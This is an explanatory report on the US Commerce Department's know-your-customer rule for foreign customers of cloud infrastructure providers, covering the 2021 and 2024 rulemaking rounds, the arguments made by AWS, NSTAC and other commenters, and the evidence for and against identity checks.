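# Amazon Web Services' comments on the US know-your-customer rule for cloud providers

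## What Commerce asked cloud providers in 2021, and what it proposed in 2024

In 2021 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sent the US Department of Commerce a comment on a planned rule. The rule would make American cloud companies find out who their foreign customers are and check what those customers tell them. This duty is called "know your customer", or KYC. It comes from banking law, which requires banks to identify customers before opening accounts.

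AWS's 2021 comment is in docket DOC-2021-0007, the public file for the rule, along with 20 others from the same round. Apparently no one has reported what AWS argued in it. AWS commented again in 2024, after Commerce had published a draft rule. The two filings are easy to mix up because Commerce kept the same docket number, but in 2021 AWS was responding only to questions, since Commerce had no draft yet.

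### Rented servers and the order of January 2021

The rule concerns infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processing, storage or networks and use them to run software they choose. For example, a shop owner who wants a website can rent a virtual server, which is a share of a machine in a cloud company's data centre, and install his own operating system and shop software on it. The cloud company maintains the hardware. Webmail is a different kind of service because the provider chooses the program.

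Someone abroad can rent a server, use it to break into an American company's network and copy its files, then wipe the server and rent another elsewhere. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, Trump (2021) justified acting on the grounds that officials struggle to obtain information through legal process before such attackers destroy the evidence and move on. Foreign resellers make this harder because they rent capacity from an American provider and rent it out again, so the provider may know who the reseller is but not who its customers are.

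That document is Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021), observers saw it as a response to the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers infected one company's software and used it against organisations including government agencies. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021), O'Brien said the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

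Trump gave Commerce 180 days to propose regulations under which providers would verify any foreign person who obtains an account. He also listed the records they would have to keep:

- the customer's name, address and national identification number
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer reaches the account, with the date and time of each visit

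Commerce was to avoid an undue burden on providers. It could also exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of customer, for example if the provider already follows good security practices against abuse.

The order's other main power, called "special measures", lets Commerce forbid or restrict the accounts of a foreign person with a pattern of obtaining US IaaS for malicious cyber activity, or of supplying it for that purpose. Commerce may do the same to everyone in a foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people do this. A country-wide measure would affect customers who had done nothing wrong, and before choosing any measure the Secretary of Commerce must weigh the harm to legitimate business and to American providers' competitiveness. The order remains in force, and a March 2026 presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the steps taken under the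 national emergency over cyberattacks that dates from 2015.

### The fifteen questions

The 180 days ended in July 2021 without a proposal. On 24 September, the Department of Commerce published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), which was only an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes an advance notice as a formal invitation to help shape a rule at a preliminary stage, when people may also advise against having a rule at all. A proposed rule comes later and usually contains the full regulatory text. The agency must base its final rule on a record that includes comments from both stages, and it may not decide by counting the comments for and against.

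In 2021 Commerce had not yet suggested a retention period or a reporting form, so companies could not object to either. Companies had until 25 October, about a month, to answer 15 numbered questions, several of which had many sub-questions.

Many of these were requests for facts. Commerce asked what providers already record about their customers, whether they know the true users behind a reseller, and how they catch people who sign up under false names. It asked how European and Californian privacy law would affect the keeping of such records. It also asked whether providers could verify foreigners without inconveniencing Americans, or whether the duty would end up covering every customer. That question was central to how the scheme would work in practice, because a provider has to ask every customer to find out which ones are foreign.

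Commerce also asked how to design the rule. One option it raised was to combine a few fixed minimum checks with "risk-based" ones that each provider would fit to its own business. It asked whether to enforce the rule only after tracing an attack to a provider, or to run regular audits and collect reports of suspicious accounts. On exemptions, it asked which industry standards should count as good security practice, and whether a provider could assess itself or would need an outside assessor. It asked whether the rule should apply to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. It also asked how the cloud business differs from finance, citing for comparison the customer checks and special measures of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering.

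In Question 14, Commerce conceded that foreign attackers can often get fake names and government documents, and asked whether it should put more weight on watching accounts over time than on checks at sign-up.

### A customer passes through the 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which had taken over this work within Commerce in 2022, published the draft on 29 January 2024, two and a half years after the order's deadline. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) contained regulatory text and was open for comment until 29 April. Two parts of it came from a later order, Executive Order 14110 of 2023: a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models, and a requirement that providers make their foreign resellers verify customers. The rest carried out the 2021 order. The core of the draft is the customer identification program, a set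 of written procedures that every US provider and its foreign resellers would have to maintain.

To illustrate the procedures, Karta is a hypothetical mapping company in Zagreb that wants two servers from an American provider. Ana owns 60 percent of Karta, Marko owns 30 percent, and a cousin owns the remaining 10 percent.

The provider would first have to work out whether Karta is a "United States person". The term covers citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. Karta is none of these. The provider would then have to ask the same about Karta's beneficial owners, the individuals who hold at least 25 percent of the company or exercise substantial control over it. Ana and Marko are beneficial owners, but the cousin is not unless he exercises substantial control. If Karta were a Delaware company with the same owners living in Zagreb,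 the rule would still apply, because an account is exempt only if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security let providers decide how to tell US persons from foreigners, but they must use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person.

Next comes a fixed list of information. Karta would give:

- its business name and any other name it trades under
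- its principal place of business, and the places where it will use the servers
- the country under whose law it exists
- the names of its beneficial owners
- its means and source of payment, such as a card number or a virtual-currency wallet
- an email address and telephone number

The provider would also log the internet addresses from which Karta manages the account, with dates and times. Commerce was inconsistent about who must supply the required information. The regulatory text applies the list to foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, but the explanation before it refers to minimum data from all prospective customers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), has the same inconsistency, with a list for foreign customers under a heading about collecting information on all customers. On either reading, an American customer would have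 to tell the provider enough to show that the rule does not apply.

The provider would then check the answers before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it could reasonably believe it knew who Karta, Ana and Marko were. The draft doesn't require any particular document. The provider might ask for an extract from the Croatian company register and two passports, or compare Karta's details with a commercial database. Its written program would have to specify when, after failed checks, it would refuse the account, allow limited use under closer monitoring while it kept trying to verify the customer, or close the account. The provider would also have to offer some redress to honest customers who failed the checks.

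If Karta passes the checks, it gets its servers. The provider would keep the file for at least two years after Karta closes the account or last uses it, restrict access to staff who need to know, and re-check the information from time to time. Karta would have to tell the provider if it added another beneficial owner.

#### Buying through a reseller

Karta might instead rent its servers from a Croatian firm that resells the American provider's capacity. That firm would need its own identification program, with the same requirements for collecting and checking information and keeping records. The American provider would be responsible for that program and would have to give Commerce a written copy within ten calendar days of a request. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed a known failing, it would have to end the relationship within 30 calendar days. An American reseller would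 itself count as a provider, though it could adopt the program of the company whose capacity it sells.

#### What goes to Commerce

The provider would normally keep the record of Ana's passport. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's draft, it would send Commerce a form each year certifying how it verifies identities and detects malicious activity, along with its number of customers and a list of its foreign resellers. It would also have to report how many foreign accounts it could not verify and explain what it plans to do about each. Commerce could inspect the provider's written program, run compliance assessments and ask for an audit. The provider would keep customer files mainly so that investigators with a legal request could get the information.

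#### The way out

A provider could avoid the identification duty by running an abuse deterrence program, which is a written plan, approved by the board or senior management, for spotting "red flags" and acting on them. A red flag might be suspicious identity papers, odd account activity, or a warning from the police or a victim of identity theft. The response could range from messaging the customer to suspending the account and notifying law enforcement. An exempt provider might let Karta sign up with an email address and a card, but it would be expected to notice if Karta's map servers began probing other people's networks.

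The Secretary would decide whether the provider's program is robust after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider voluntarily gives investigators forensic information and whether it takes part in an industry consortium for sharing threat data. An exempt provider would report every year, and the Secretary could withdraw the exemption at any time. The exemption partly reflects the idea in question 14 that monitoring what accounts do may be more useful than checking identity documents at sign-up. But Commerce would grant exemptions case by case, and the ordinary rule would still begin with checking those documents.

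#### Special measures and penalties

Karta could lose its servers even after passing every check if Commerce imposed a special measure on Karta's home country. Under the draft, Commerce would publish its reasons in an unclassified determination, and each measure would last no more than 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

A provider could face a civil penalty for violations such as having no identification program or continuing to deal with a reseller that has none. The maximum is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a customer as small as Karta, the fixed sum would be greater. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

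### Commerce's account of the 2021 comments

When Commerce published the draft, it said in a press release that it had incorporated many of the 2021 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). The draft opens with a summary of those comments, and their influence is easy to trace in some places.

The draft follows public comments most clearly on national identification numbers. Trump's order had included them in the list of records, but the Bureau of Industry and Security removed them, explaining that public feedback had persuaded it that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and was not needed to establish identity. The draft also leaves out foreign subsidiaries, and commenters who addressed that question had said that covering them would exceed the order. Commenters also asked for a risk-based approach, and the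 draft lets each provider design its own checks above the fixed minimum.

Commenters disagreed on other points. Many hoped that following published best practices would spare them the cost of compliance, while some opposed any exemptions as contrary to the order's purpose. Commerce proposed keeping exemptions but requiring providers to apply for them. Some commenters wanted the broadest possible definition of a provider, while others feared that a broad definition would cover companies that sell only finished software or development platforms. Commerce kept the order's definition, any United States person that offers an IaaS product, and specified that it includes American resellers. It also kept the order's definition of an IaaS product, which it called expansive. It read that definition as covering proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their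 visitors, but not domain name registration.

Commerce reported that commenters "generally supported" verifying the identity of all prospective customers, which goes further than the order. Some commenters objected that no such rule would work because attackers are savvy enough to get around identity checks. Commerce's summary includes this objection but does not rebut it. Commenters also said that providers don't all collect the same data at sign-up, though they normally collect an email address and a payment method.

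Most commenters expected the rule to be a burden. Commerce agreed that it would cost at least some providers money and estimated the total at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide in large part because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure is based on 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though Commerce thought most of them probably do not resell IaaS. Some commenters warned that special measures would lead foreign customers to move to non-American clouds. Commerce answered that it had tried to keep costs to US businesses down and had looked to the Treasury's sanctions procedures as a model, as other commenters had suggested.

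The summary does not name AWS or any other commenter. It refers only to "many", "most", "some" and "others" among 21 submissions, so AWS could be in any of those groups, including those that got what they asked for.

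## What AWS and other opponents of mandatory identity checks argued

### AWS's two comments

The contents of AWS's 2021 comment remain unknown, but Friedman (2024) quoted from its 2024 comment in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, a short report for the trade news service Inside Cybersecurity. AWS told Commerce that the proposed rule would be ineffective and "actually would detract from" the government's national security objectives. It said the rule could drive customers to foreign cloud companies and to "less secure on-premises infrastructure" (servers that customers own and run themselves). It also said the rule would divert resources from effective work against malicious activity.

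AWS was claiming more than that the rule would waste money. On its account, the United States would be less secure with the rule than without it. The part of the argument about customers needs three premises:

- Some honest customers would dislike the checks enough to leave American providers, or never sign up.
- Those customers would go to foreign providers or run their own servers.
- American security would lose more from this than it gained from the checks.

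Karta, the hypothetical mapping company in Zagreb, could rent its two servers from a German company that doesn't ask for passports. If a hacker took them over, American investigators could not simply send a legal request to an American provider. Or Karta could buy two machines and keep them in its office, where they might go months without security updates and become easier for anyone to hack.

The argument about resources depends on a different premise, that AWS would divert money and staff to identity checks from the teams that now look for abuse. If AWS hired more people for the checks instead, its costs would rise but it would catch as many attackers as before.

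According to Friedman, AWS urged Commerce to clarify the proposal. That leaves open whether AWS also wanted Commerce to drop identity checks, collect less data or exempt companies like AWS.

### An advisory report co-led by Amazon

Between the two filings, Amazon executives helped write a report to the president that opposed identity checks. It came from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of technology and telecommunications executives. The White House had asked the panel in December 2022 to study how foreign attackers abuse American infrastructure. Amazon's Stephen Schmidt and Broadcom's Hock Tan, co-chairs of the subcommittee that produced the draft, presented it on 26 September 2023, and the members approved it unanimously, according to the minutes, NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023). The draft, NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure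 by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), lists Jordana Siegel of AWS as a co-lead of the working group and three other AWS employees as subcommittee members. Microsoft, Google and Oracle also had employees on the subcommittee.

The committee concluded that making providers verify foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse. Tan said, slightly more cautiously, at the meeting that such requirements "alone" were unlikely to reduce it. The committee also found that no one can quickly and reliably tell foreign users from domestic ones across millions of routine sign-ups. Extra checks on foreigners would therefore give attackers another reason to pose as Americans.

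NSTAC based these conclusions on briefings from officials, companies and outside experts. The committee acknowledged that the scale of the abuse is poorly documented and that no one had shown it a rigorous study of the trade-offs. Its prediction about identity checks is expert opinion, much of it from companies that would have to carry them out.

The report is better evidence of Amazon's thinking than a trade association's letter would be, because Schmidt, the company's security chief, presented it in public. But it is not a substitute for AWS's missing 2021 comment. An Amazon spokesperson stressed that Schmidt had co-authored it as a member of the committee, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*.

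### Why opponents expected the checks to fail

The most common objection was that attackers would lie about their identity. The software trade group BSA (2021) filed its comment on 25 October 2021, the day of the deadline. A week later, Friedman (2021) quoted BSA's argument in *Cloud Service Providers Argue for 'Risk-Based Approach' To Prevent Abuse* that anyone skilled enough to launch attacks from American servers is also skilled enough to evade the data requirements. BSA added that foreign governments support many of these attackers.

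In its 2021 letter *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, gave examples of how malicious customers could evade identity checks. They could pay with stolen cards, hide behind chains of shell companies or buy accounts that someone else had already verified. The people Commerce most wanted to find would be the most likely to try. ITIF saw some merit in collecting more information about business customers, because it could help in legal action against spammers, counterfeiters and distributors of malware, but it objected that providers had no reasonable way to carry out the checks.

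ITIF argued that Americans would also have to prove their identity, because otherwise any foreigner could pose as one. It said few countries have electronic identity systems that a foreign company can query, so staff would have to examine passports and company registrations by hand, remotely and in many languages, which would delay new accounts. In its response to the 2024 proposal, *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF still supported the order's goal and still called the proposed solutions ineffective.

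Inside Cybersecurity reported in 2021 that Microsoft and Google Cloud had asked the Commerce Department to walk back the plan, arguing that their existing measures against abuse already met the government's objectives. Microsoft was also concerned about relying on providers to verify national identity when attackers are so sophisticated. The "risk-based approach" in the article's headline means giving most attention to the customers and behaviour most likely to cause harm, instead of applying the same checks to everyone.

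The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), the country's main business lobby, said that instead of checking identity documents, providers watch accounts for unusual behaviour and shut down the ones that attackers are using. This works even if the name on the account is false. The Chamber conceded that the industry had not agreed on best practices for this monitoring. It also complained that the 2021 know-your-customer order duplicated President Biden's May 2021 order on federal cybersecurity, which already dealt with cloud security and the sharing of threat information.

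Several opponents rejected the comparison with banks. Voci (2024), writing for the Chamber on the later proposal, argued that bank checks work within a global system of agreements and shared standards. Cloud companies have no such system, and foreign providers generally don't verify identities. People who briefed NSTAC also pointed out that customers open cloud accounts much faster than bank accounts. NSTAC found no data or study comparing the two industries.

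Critics raised two objections about resellers that are hard to satisfy together. Some of NSTAC's briefers complained that identity rules would miss the real culprit, who is often a foreign reseller's customer rather than the American provider's. Commerce's 2024 draft covered those customers by making providers responsible for their resellers' identity checks. BSA (2024) then objected that a provider can't see into a reseller's systems and so can't judge whether the reseller is making an honest effort.

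### What opponents expected honest customers to do

ITIF thought that law-abiding foreigners might choose a non-American provider to avoid sending scans of their identity papers. A provider holding thousands of such scans would also attract hackers. NSTAC reported a fear that attackers' demand for convincing identities would enlarge the market for stolen ones. One of its briefers worried that people living under authoritarian governments might avoid American servers in case their own security services obtained the records.

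In 2021 the Chamber was most worried about Europe. The European Union's highest court had struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, in part over American surveillance, and Washington and Brussels were negotiating a replacement. The Chamber argued that an order to collect and keep foreigners' identity data could revive the same concerns and help European governments that already favoured excluding American cloud companies. A replacement was in place by July 2023, and Voci then argued that the rule would put it at risk.

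ITIF made a similar argument about special measures, Commerce's power to restrict foreign accounts. It wrote that foreign customers already worry about US government access to their systems and that this power would worry them more. ITIF also considered the power unnecessary because Commerce can already use export controls, including its Entity List of restricted foreign companies and organisations.

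NSTAC's briefers expected Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei to gain the most, especially in emerging markets where customers care less about Chinese data collection. The closest thing to direct evidence came from one briefer, who said their company's business in another country suffered significantly under that government's identity rules because customers did not want to hand over the extra information. NSTAC did not name the company or the country or give any figures, so it is hard to know how much the experience would apply to AWS or Microsoft.

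### NetChoice's letter and its members

The trade association NetChoice made many of these points more strongly. Szabo (2024), in *Comment of NetChoice*, called the identity requirements "overly burdensome" and "not sufficiently targeted", and warned that they could help foreign competitors. He proposed voluntary best practices, criteria aimed at high-risk foreign customers, international cooperation and more security research.

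The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* noted that NetChoice represents Amazon and Google. A footnote in the letter states that NetChoice's views are not necessarily those of its members, so the letter can't be assumed to represent AWS's position. NetChoice's members have different businesses, and one can disagree with a letter without leaving the association. The letter also covers many subjects besides identity checks and doesn't indicate which members wanted which parts.

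Szabo devoted one of the four main sections of his letter to the government's dependence on Microsoft, which competes with both Amazon and Google in cloud computing. He warned that the proposal could deepen that dependence but did not explain how checks on foreign customers would do so. Amazon might have welcomed this attack on Microsoft or been embarrassed by it, but the letter contains no evidence either way.

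BSA's letters are weaker evidence still. Its 2024 membership list includes Microsoft, Oracle and IBM but neither Amazon nor Google.

### Rescind, narrow or exempt

The opponents agreed on much of the diagnosis but asked Commerce for different things.

In 2021 the Chamber wanted the government to rescind the order, and ITIF called that the ideal outcome. Commerce could not revoke a presidential order itself, so ITIF offered the fallback of relying on the order's section about voluntary cooperation. Companies and officials could share methods for detecting abuse and work together to stop unscrupulous resellers. By 2024 the Chamber was asking the government to "revise or rescind" the order, and most of its letter was about how to revise the rule.

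Other opponents accepted that there would be a rule and tried to make it smaller. Commerce received nearly 500 comments on the 2024 proposal, Friedman reported, compared with 21 in 2021. One was Microsoft's filing of 29 April. As Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, described it, the company wanted Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective" data requirements and so reduce what providers must collect. BSA was more specific. It asked Commerce to:

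- let customers use their accounts while the provider is still verifying them
- stop asking where customers will use the service, since one customer may connect from dozens of places
- have providers keep records for at most 90 days instead of two years
- replace the yearly certification with a report only when a provider's procedures change significantly

The Chamber proposed applying the checks only to customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting customers from allies and major trading partners. Karta would probably be exempt, because Croatia belongs to NATO. But the Chamber had also argued that attackers hide their location and pass as Americans, and attackers who can do that could also pass as Croatians.

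The third request was to make the abuse deterrence exemption, rather than identity checks, the main focus of the rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and ten other groups, including the Chamber, asked Commerce for this in a joint letter (CCIA, 2024). They wrote that NSTAC had recommended an abuse deterrence program as the better option, which slightly overstates NSTAC's position. NSTAC had recommended that, before Commerce imposed any duty to collect data, a joint task force of government and industry agree on best practices that Commerce could use as a basis for exemptions. Schmidt presented the task force recommendation, which is the closest thing on record to an Amazon executive backing a particular alternative.

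Supporters of the exemption disliked Commerce's draft version because a provider could spend heavily on an abuse program and then be refused the exemption, or lose it at any time. The Chamber wanted a deadline for decisions, written reasons for refusals and a right of appeal. Under its proposal, a provider would not have to build an identification program while it waited, and would have at least two years after the decision to build one. BSA preferred to replace applications with automatic exemptions for providers that met recognised standards, such as international cybersecurity certifications, which Commerce could check later.

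Large providers that already have teams looking for abuse could get the exemption most easily. NSTAC and the Chamber both acknowledged that smaller providers often lack the tools. Those providers could have to do the identity checks that their larger competitors avoided. NSTAC wanted its task force to find ways to pay for better practices at small companies. The Chamber asked that any identification duty vary with a provider's size and risk.

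## The case for identifying customers, and the points in dispute

### Who pays for an anonymous account

Opponents of the rule generally assumed that providers already have good reasons to fight abuse. NSTAC mentioned two: abusive customers often don't pay their bills, and their attacks can damage the provider's reputation. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, made the economic case for the rule in its *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking*, sent to Commerce in 2021. Its argument starts from doubt that such reasons are enough.

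If an attacker rents a server for $20 and uses it to steal a manufacturer's designs, the provider earns $20 and the manufacturer bears the loss. Identity checks would cost the provider money and put off some honest customers, so a provider that considers only its own finances will check less than would be best for everyone. The group wrote, more cautiously, that providers "may not adequately internalize" these social costs. This is a reason to think providers might check too little, but it doesn't establish how much more they should check.

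The group wanted a fairly light rule. Providers would collect minimal information at sign-up, verify customers again from time to time and choose their own technology. The group expected this to give investigators what they need in most cases but not all. It also thought that some effect on American customers did not justify abandoning the rule, because anonymity is one value among several.

TorrentFreak's *Research Center*, a news report on the filing, noted that the Motion Picture Association also backed Trump's order and had given the group $200,000, according to a 2018 tax filing. The film industry wants to identify people who run pirate sites, so concern about foreign hackers was not the only reason for supporting the rule. The donation is a reason to want evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the economic argument wrong.

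The government's case is mostly about what happens after an attack. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that when attackers abandon one server for another, it is also hard to identify victims and help them repair their networks. If an investigator knows which card an attacker used to pay for one malicious server, she can look for other servers paid for with the same card, and then for the companies attacked from those servers. This can work even if the name on the account is false, as long as the attacker reuses details.

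NSTAC's report contains some support for this, though in an appendix on how the internet works rather than in its discussion of identity checks. Companies that sell domain names have published less about who owns each domain since European privacy law became stricter. NSTAC wrote that this has made it harder to connect one malicious domain to others and see the full extent of an attacker's network. However, cloud providers already see customers' billing details and login locations, so a mandatory check would often add to existing information about who a customer is.

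In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Allison and Triolo (2024) pointed out that, besides stopping hackers, the 2024 proposal was meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to get around controls on advanced chips and to show the government who was training powerful AI models. They expected complaints from industry and allies to change details of the rule but not to stop it. Checks that do little against hackers might still help with the other two aims.

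### Attackers with false names

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) that an attacker could pay an American to open the account, a trick ITIF had not listed. The institute thought this could leave everyone with a false sense of security.

*Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025) reports that AI-generated identity documents, faces and voices are increasingly good at fooling security staff. But it also describes providers checking identities voluntarily. If a new customer looks suspicious, a provider may ask them to turn off software that hides their location. Some providers ask to see government identification through the customer's camera, and in rare cases a provider hires another company to verify someone fully.

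These steps presumably catch some attackers, or providers wouldn't take them. NSTAC reported that some companies may refuse an account when the mailing address doesn't match the internet address, and that such measures make abuse harder but don't eliminate it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether checking every foreign customer would catch many attackers whom selective checks miss.

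How well identity checks work probably depends on the attacker. A petty criminal with one stolen card may give up when a provider asks for a passport, but an intelligence service can supply one. This is a serious weakness in a rule meant to protect national security, though the rule could still stop many less capable criminals.

Attackers can also avoid opening an account at all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a "robust criminal market" in stolen cloud logins, often for dormant accounts. If Karta, the hypothetical mapping company in Zagreb, forgot about its servers and a hacker bought the login, the provider would have accurate records of Karta but none identifying the hacker. Kelly and Saade also cite two networks of hijacked devices that US authorities disrupted in 2024. Hackers affiliated with the Russian military used one of hundreds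 of routers, and Chinese state-sponsored hackers ran another of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices. Identity checks on cloud customers would not have affected either network.

Some of NSTAC's briefers predicted that attackers would respond by moving to uncooperative providers abroad. This fits poorly with the claim that the checks are easy to evade, because attackers who can pass them have little reason to move. Those who moved would also lose the appearance of operating from inside the United States, which is part of the reason foreign hackers rent American servers, according to Kelly and Saade. NSTAC acknowledged that such a move could create opportunities for agencies that gather intelligence abroad and problems for those that rely on American legal process.

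No one has measured how many attackers would give up, lie successfully or move elsewhere. A government official who briefed NSTAC admitted having no data on whether the requirement would be useful.

### Banking as a test case

American banks have had to watch for money laundering since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, so banking is the nearest thing to a trial of customer identification rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reviews this history and proposes identity checks for customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. Egan and Heim favour such checks, but the history they describe includes many problems.

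From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the law's reporting requirements, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply across the industry. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in one day, so a customer with $27,000 in cash might deposit $9,000 on each of three days to avoid a report. Congress eventually made this practice, called "structuring", a crime.

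Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. Commerce's highest estimate for the cloud rule was $171.7 million, less than one two-hundredth of that. The two aren't directly comparable, because the banking figure covers far more than identity checks, but banking shows that a compliance system can become very expensive as it grows. None of these figures shows how much money laundering the system prevented. The rise in reports after 1985 is evidence that banks started obeying the law, but it doesn't show that laundering money became harder. Some financial-sector representatives told NSTAC that they considered their own customer checks of limited use.

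Half a million dollars was not much for a large bank even in 1985, so the sign that regulators had begun enforcing the law may have mattered more than the amount. Enforcement should matter for cloud providers too. If Commerce issued a rule but rarely audited anyone, cloud providers would probably behave as banks did in the 1970s.

Under the 2024 proposal, owners could use structuring to avoid identification by dividing their shares instead of their transactions. The identification duty has no dollar threshold, but it does have a 25 percent threshold for beneficial owners. Ana, who owns 60 percent of Karta, could keep 20 percent and put 20 percent in the name of each of two relatives, leaving all three below the threshold. The provider would still have to identify her if she kept substantial control of the company, but it would first have to discover that she had kept it. Banks face a similar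 problem with shell companies. The Treasury responded with a rule, due to start in January 2024, that required companies to report who controls them.

Other parts of the banking system have no equivalent in the cloud. Kelly and Saade stress that "know your customer" rules in banking require banks to monitor what customers do, as well as identify them when they open accounts. The 2024 proposal largely treats identification and monitoring as alternatives, so banking experience is not good evidence that identity checks work on their own.

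Cloud providers are also less able than banks to monitor customers. A bank can see the amount of a payment and where it goes, but most IaaS providers can't see what their customers are running. Banks file reports on suspicious activity, and NSTAC considered whether cloud companies should do the same. It did not receive enough information to judge what activity would count as suspicious or how the reports would help.

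The lack of international cooperation, which Voci raised, may be the largest difference. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fail to apply proper safeguards. The Egmont Group connects 166 national financial intelligence units. A money launderer who leaves an American bank will face similar questions at many foreign banks, while a hacker who changes cloud provider often won't.

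### Customers who might leave

One of NSTAC's briefers said that banks' overseas customers had not complained about identity checks, because foreign banks follow similar rules. This suggests that customers will put up with checks when they can't avoid them. The banks' experience is therefore little reassurance to American cloud providers if they would be the only ones checking.

AWS and other opponents predicted that customers would leave, but the only company reported to have experienced this is still the unnamed one that told NSTAC about another government's rules. Allison and Triolo reported that AWS, Microsoft and Google together held about two-thirds of a global IaaS market worth roughly $180 billion. A manufacturer that has built its systems around AWS would have to pay engineers to rebuild them elsewhere, whereas Karta could move its two servers much more easily. New and small customers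 would probably be more likely to leave, and they also bring in less money.

Foreign governments might matter more than individual customers. Allison and Triolo shared the Chamber's worry that the rule would help Europeans who favour local cloud companies. They compared the proposal with the CLOUD Act of 2018, which made it easier for American courts to obtain data held on overseas servers and provoked a backlash in France. But in April 2024 they observed that the proposal had attracted much less attention in Europe and Japan than the CLOUD Act had.

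Providers that already ask some new customers for identification could collect better evidence by counting how many abandon the sign-up at that point. The counts would need careful interpretation, since these customers already looked suspicious, but they would be more useful than another prediction.

### Passports and stored records

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights organisation, made the most detailed privacy criticism, though it supports the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American servers. Its first concern was for Americans, because few documents prove that a customer is a US person. A passport or green card would do, and possibly a birth certificate, but not a driver's licence, because foreign visitors can get one.

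Because the proposal doesn't explain what other evidence would be enough, the organisation expected many providers to ask for documents and keep copies in case Commerce audited them. Those files would cover journalists, dissidents and others whom exposure could endanger. The organisation asked Commerce to specify acceptable evidence and require providers to destroy the documents promptly after checking them. This seems a reasonable compromise, though Commerce would then need another way to confirm that providers had checked the documents.

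The Center for Democracy & Technology called the two-year record-keeping requirement disproportionate because it would apply to every foreign customer, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong. It asked for the requirement to cover less data and a shorter period. Like ITIF, it worried that stored records would attract hackers and that customers would go elsewhere.

A shorter retention period could leave investigators without records they need. If an attacker abandoned a server at the end of February and the victim discovered the theft in July, the provider would still have the customer file under the two-year rule, but could have deleted it in May under the 90-day limit that BSA proposed.

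In a brief reply on European privacy law, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security said it had tried to make the rule consistent with international obligations, so that the data collected would either fall outside the law's protection or be covered by an exemption. The Center for Democracy & Technology still saw a conflict with Europe's requirement to delete personal data that is no longer in use. The center also objected to the separate duty to report AI training, citing the Stored Communications Act, which limits how the US government can obtain customer records. It did not claim that keeping the records would break American law.

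### Watching accounts instead

NSTAC described several ways providers already look for abuse. Some give new customers only a little computing power and increase it as they earn trust. Others train software on records of past abusive accounts, then use it to refuse new customers or score how trustworthy they are. Some also use automated tools to spot attackers who have taken over honest customers' accounts.

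Kelly and Saade concluded that checks at sign-up would be expensive "without commensurate risk reduction". They preferred abuse deterrence programs, especially if providers formed a consortium to share what they learn. One member of their working group said this sharing is needed because attackers now spread their work over several clouds, so a provider may notice activity on a competitor's platform and be unable to act on it.

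The consortium could use federated learning. Each provider would train a copy of a shared detection model on its own customers' data and send only the model changes to a central server, which would combine them. Each provider could then learn from attacks on the others without handing over customer records. Adding random noise to the changes would protect customers further but could make the model less accurate.

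This plan is plausible, but neither Kelly and Saade nor NSTAC tested whether monitoring reduces abuse more than identity checks do. Kelly and Saade relied on desk research, interviews and a year of meetings with a working group made up mostly of cloud providers, and Microsoft paid for part of the project. Because the two studies overlap, their agreement is weaker support than two separate investigations would have provided. Kelly briefed NSTAC while he was at the National Security Council, and three people from the institute he later joined also briefed it.

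Kelly and Saade acknowledged that monitoring can miss attackers, who may leave accounts idle for long periods or use them normally, and that it conflicts with the privacy customers expect. They advised against making government agencies standing members of the consortium, partly because the public might think the consortium was a surveillance program. NSTAC noted that a provider can also mistake an honest customer for an attacker and shut down a legitimate business, and that the provider has little legal protection if it does.

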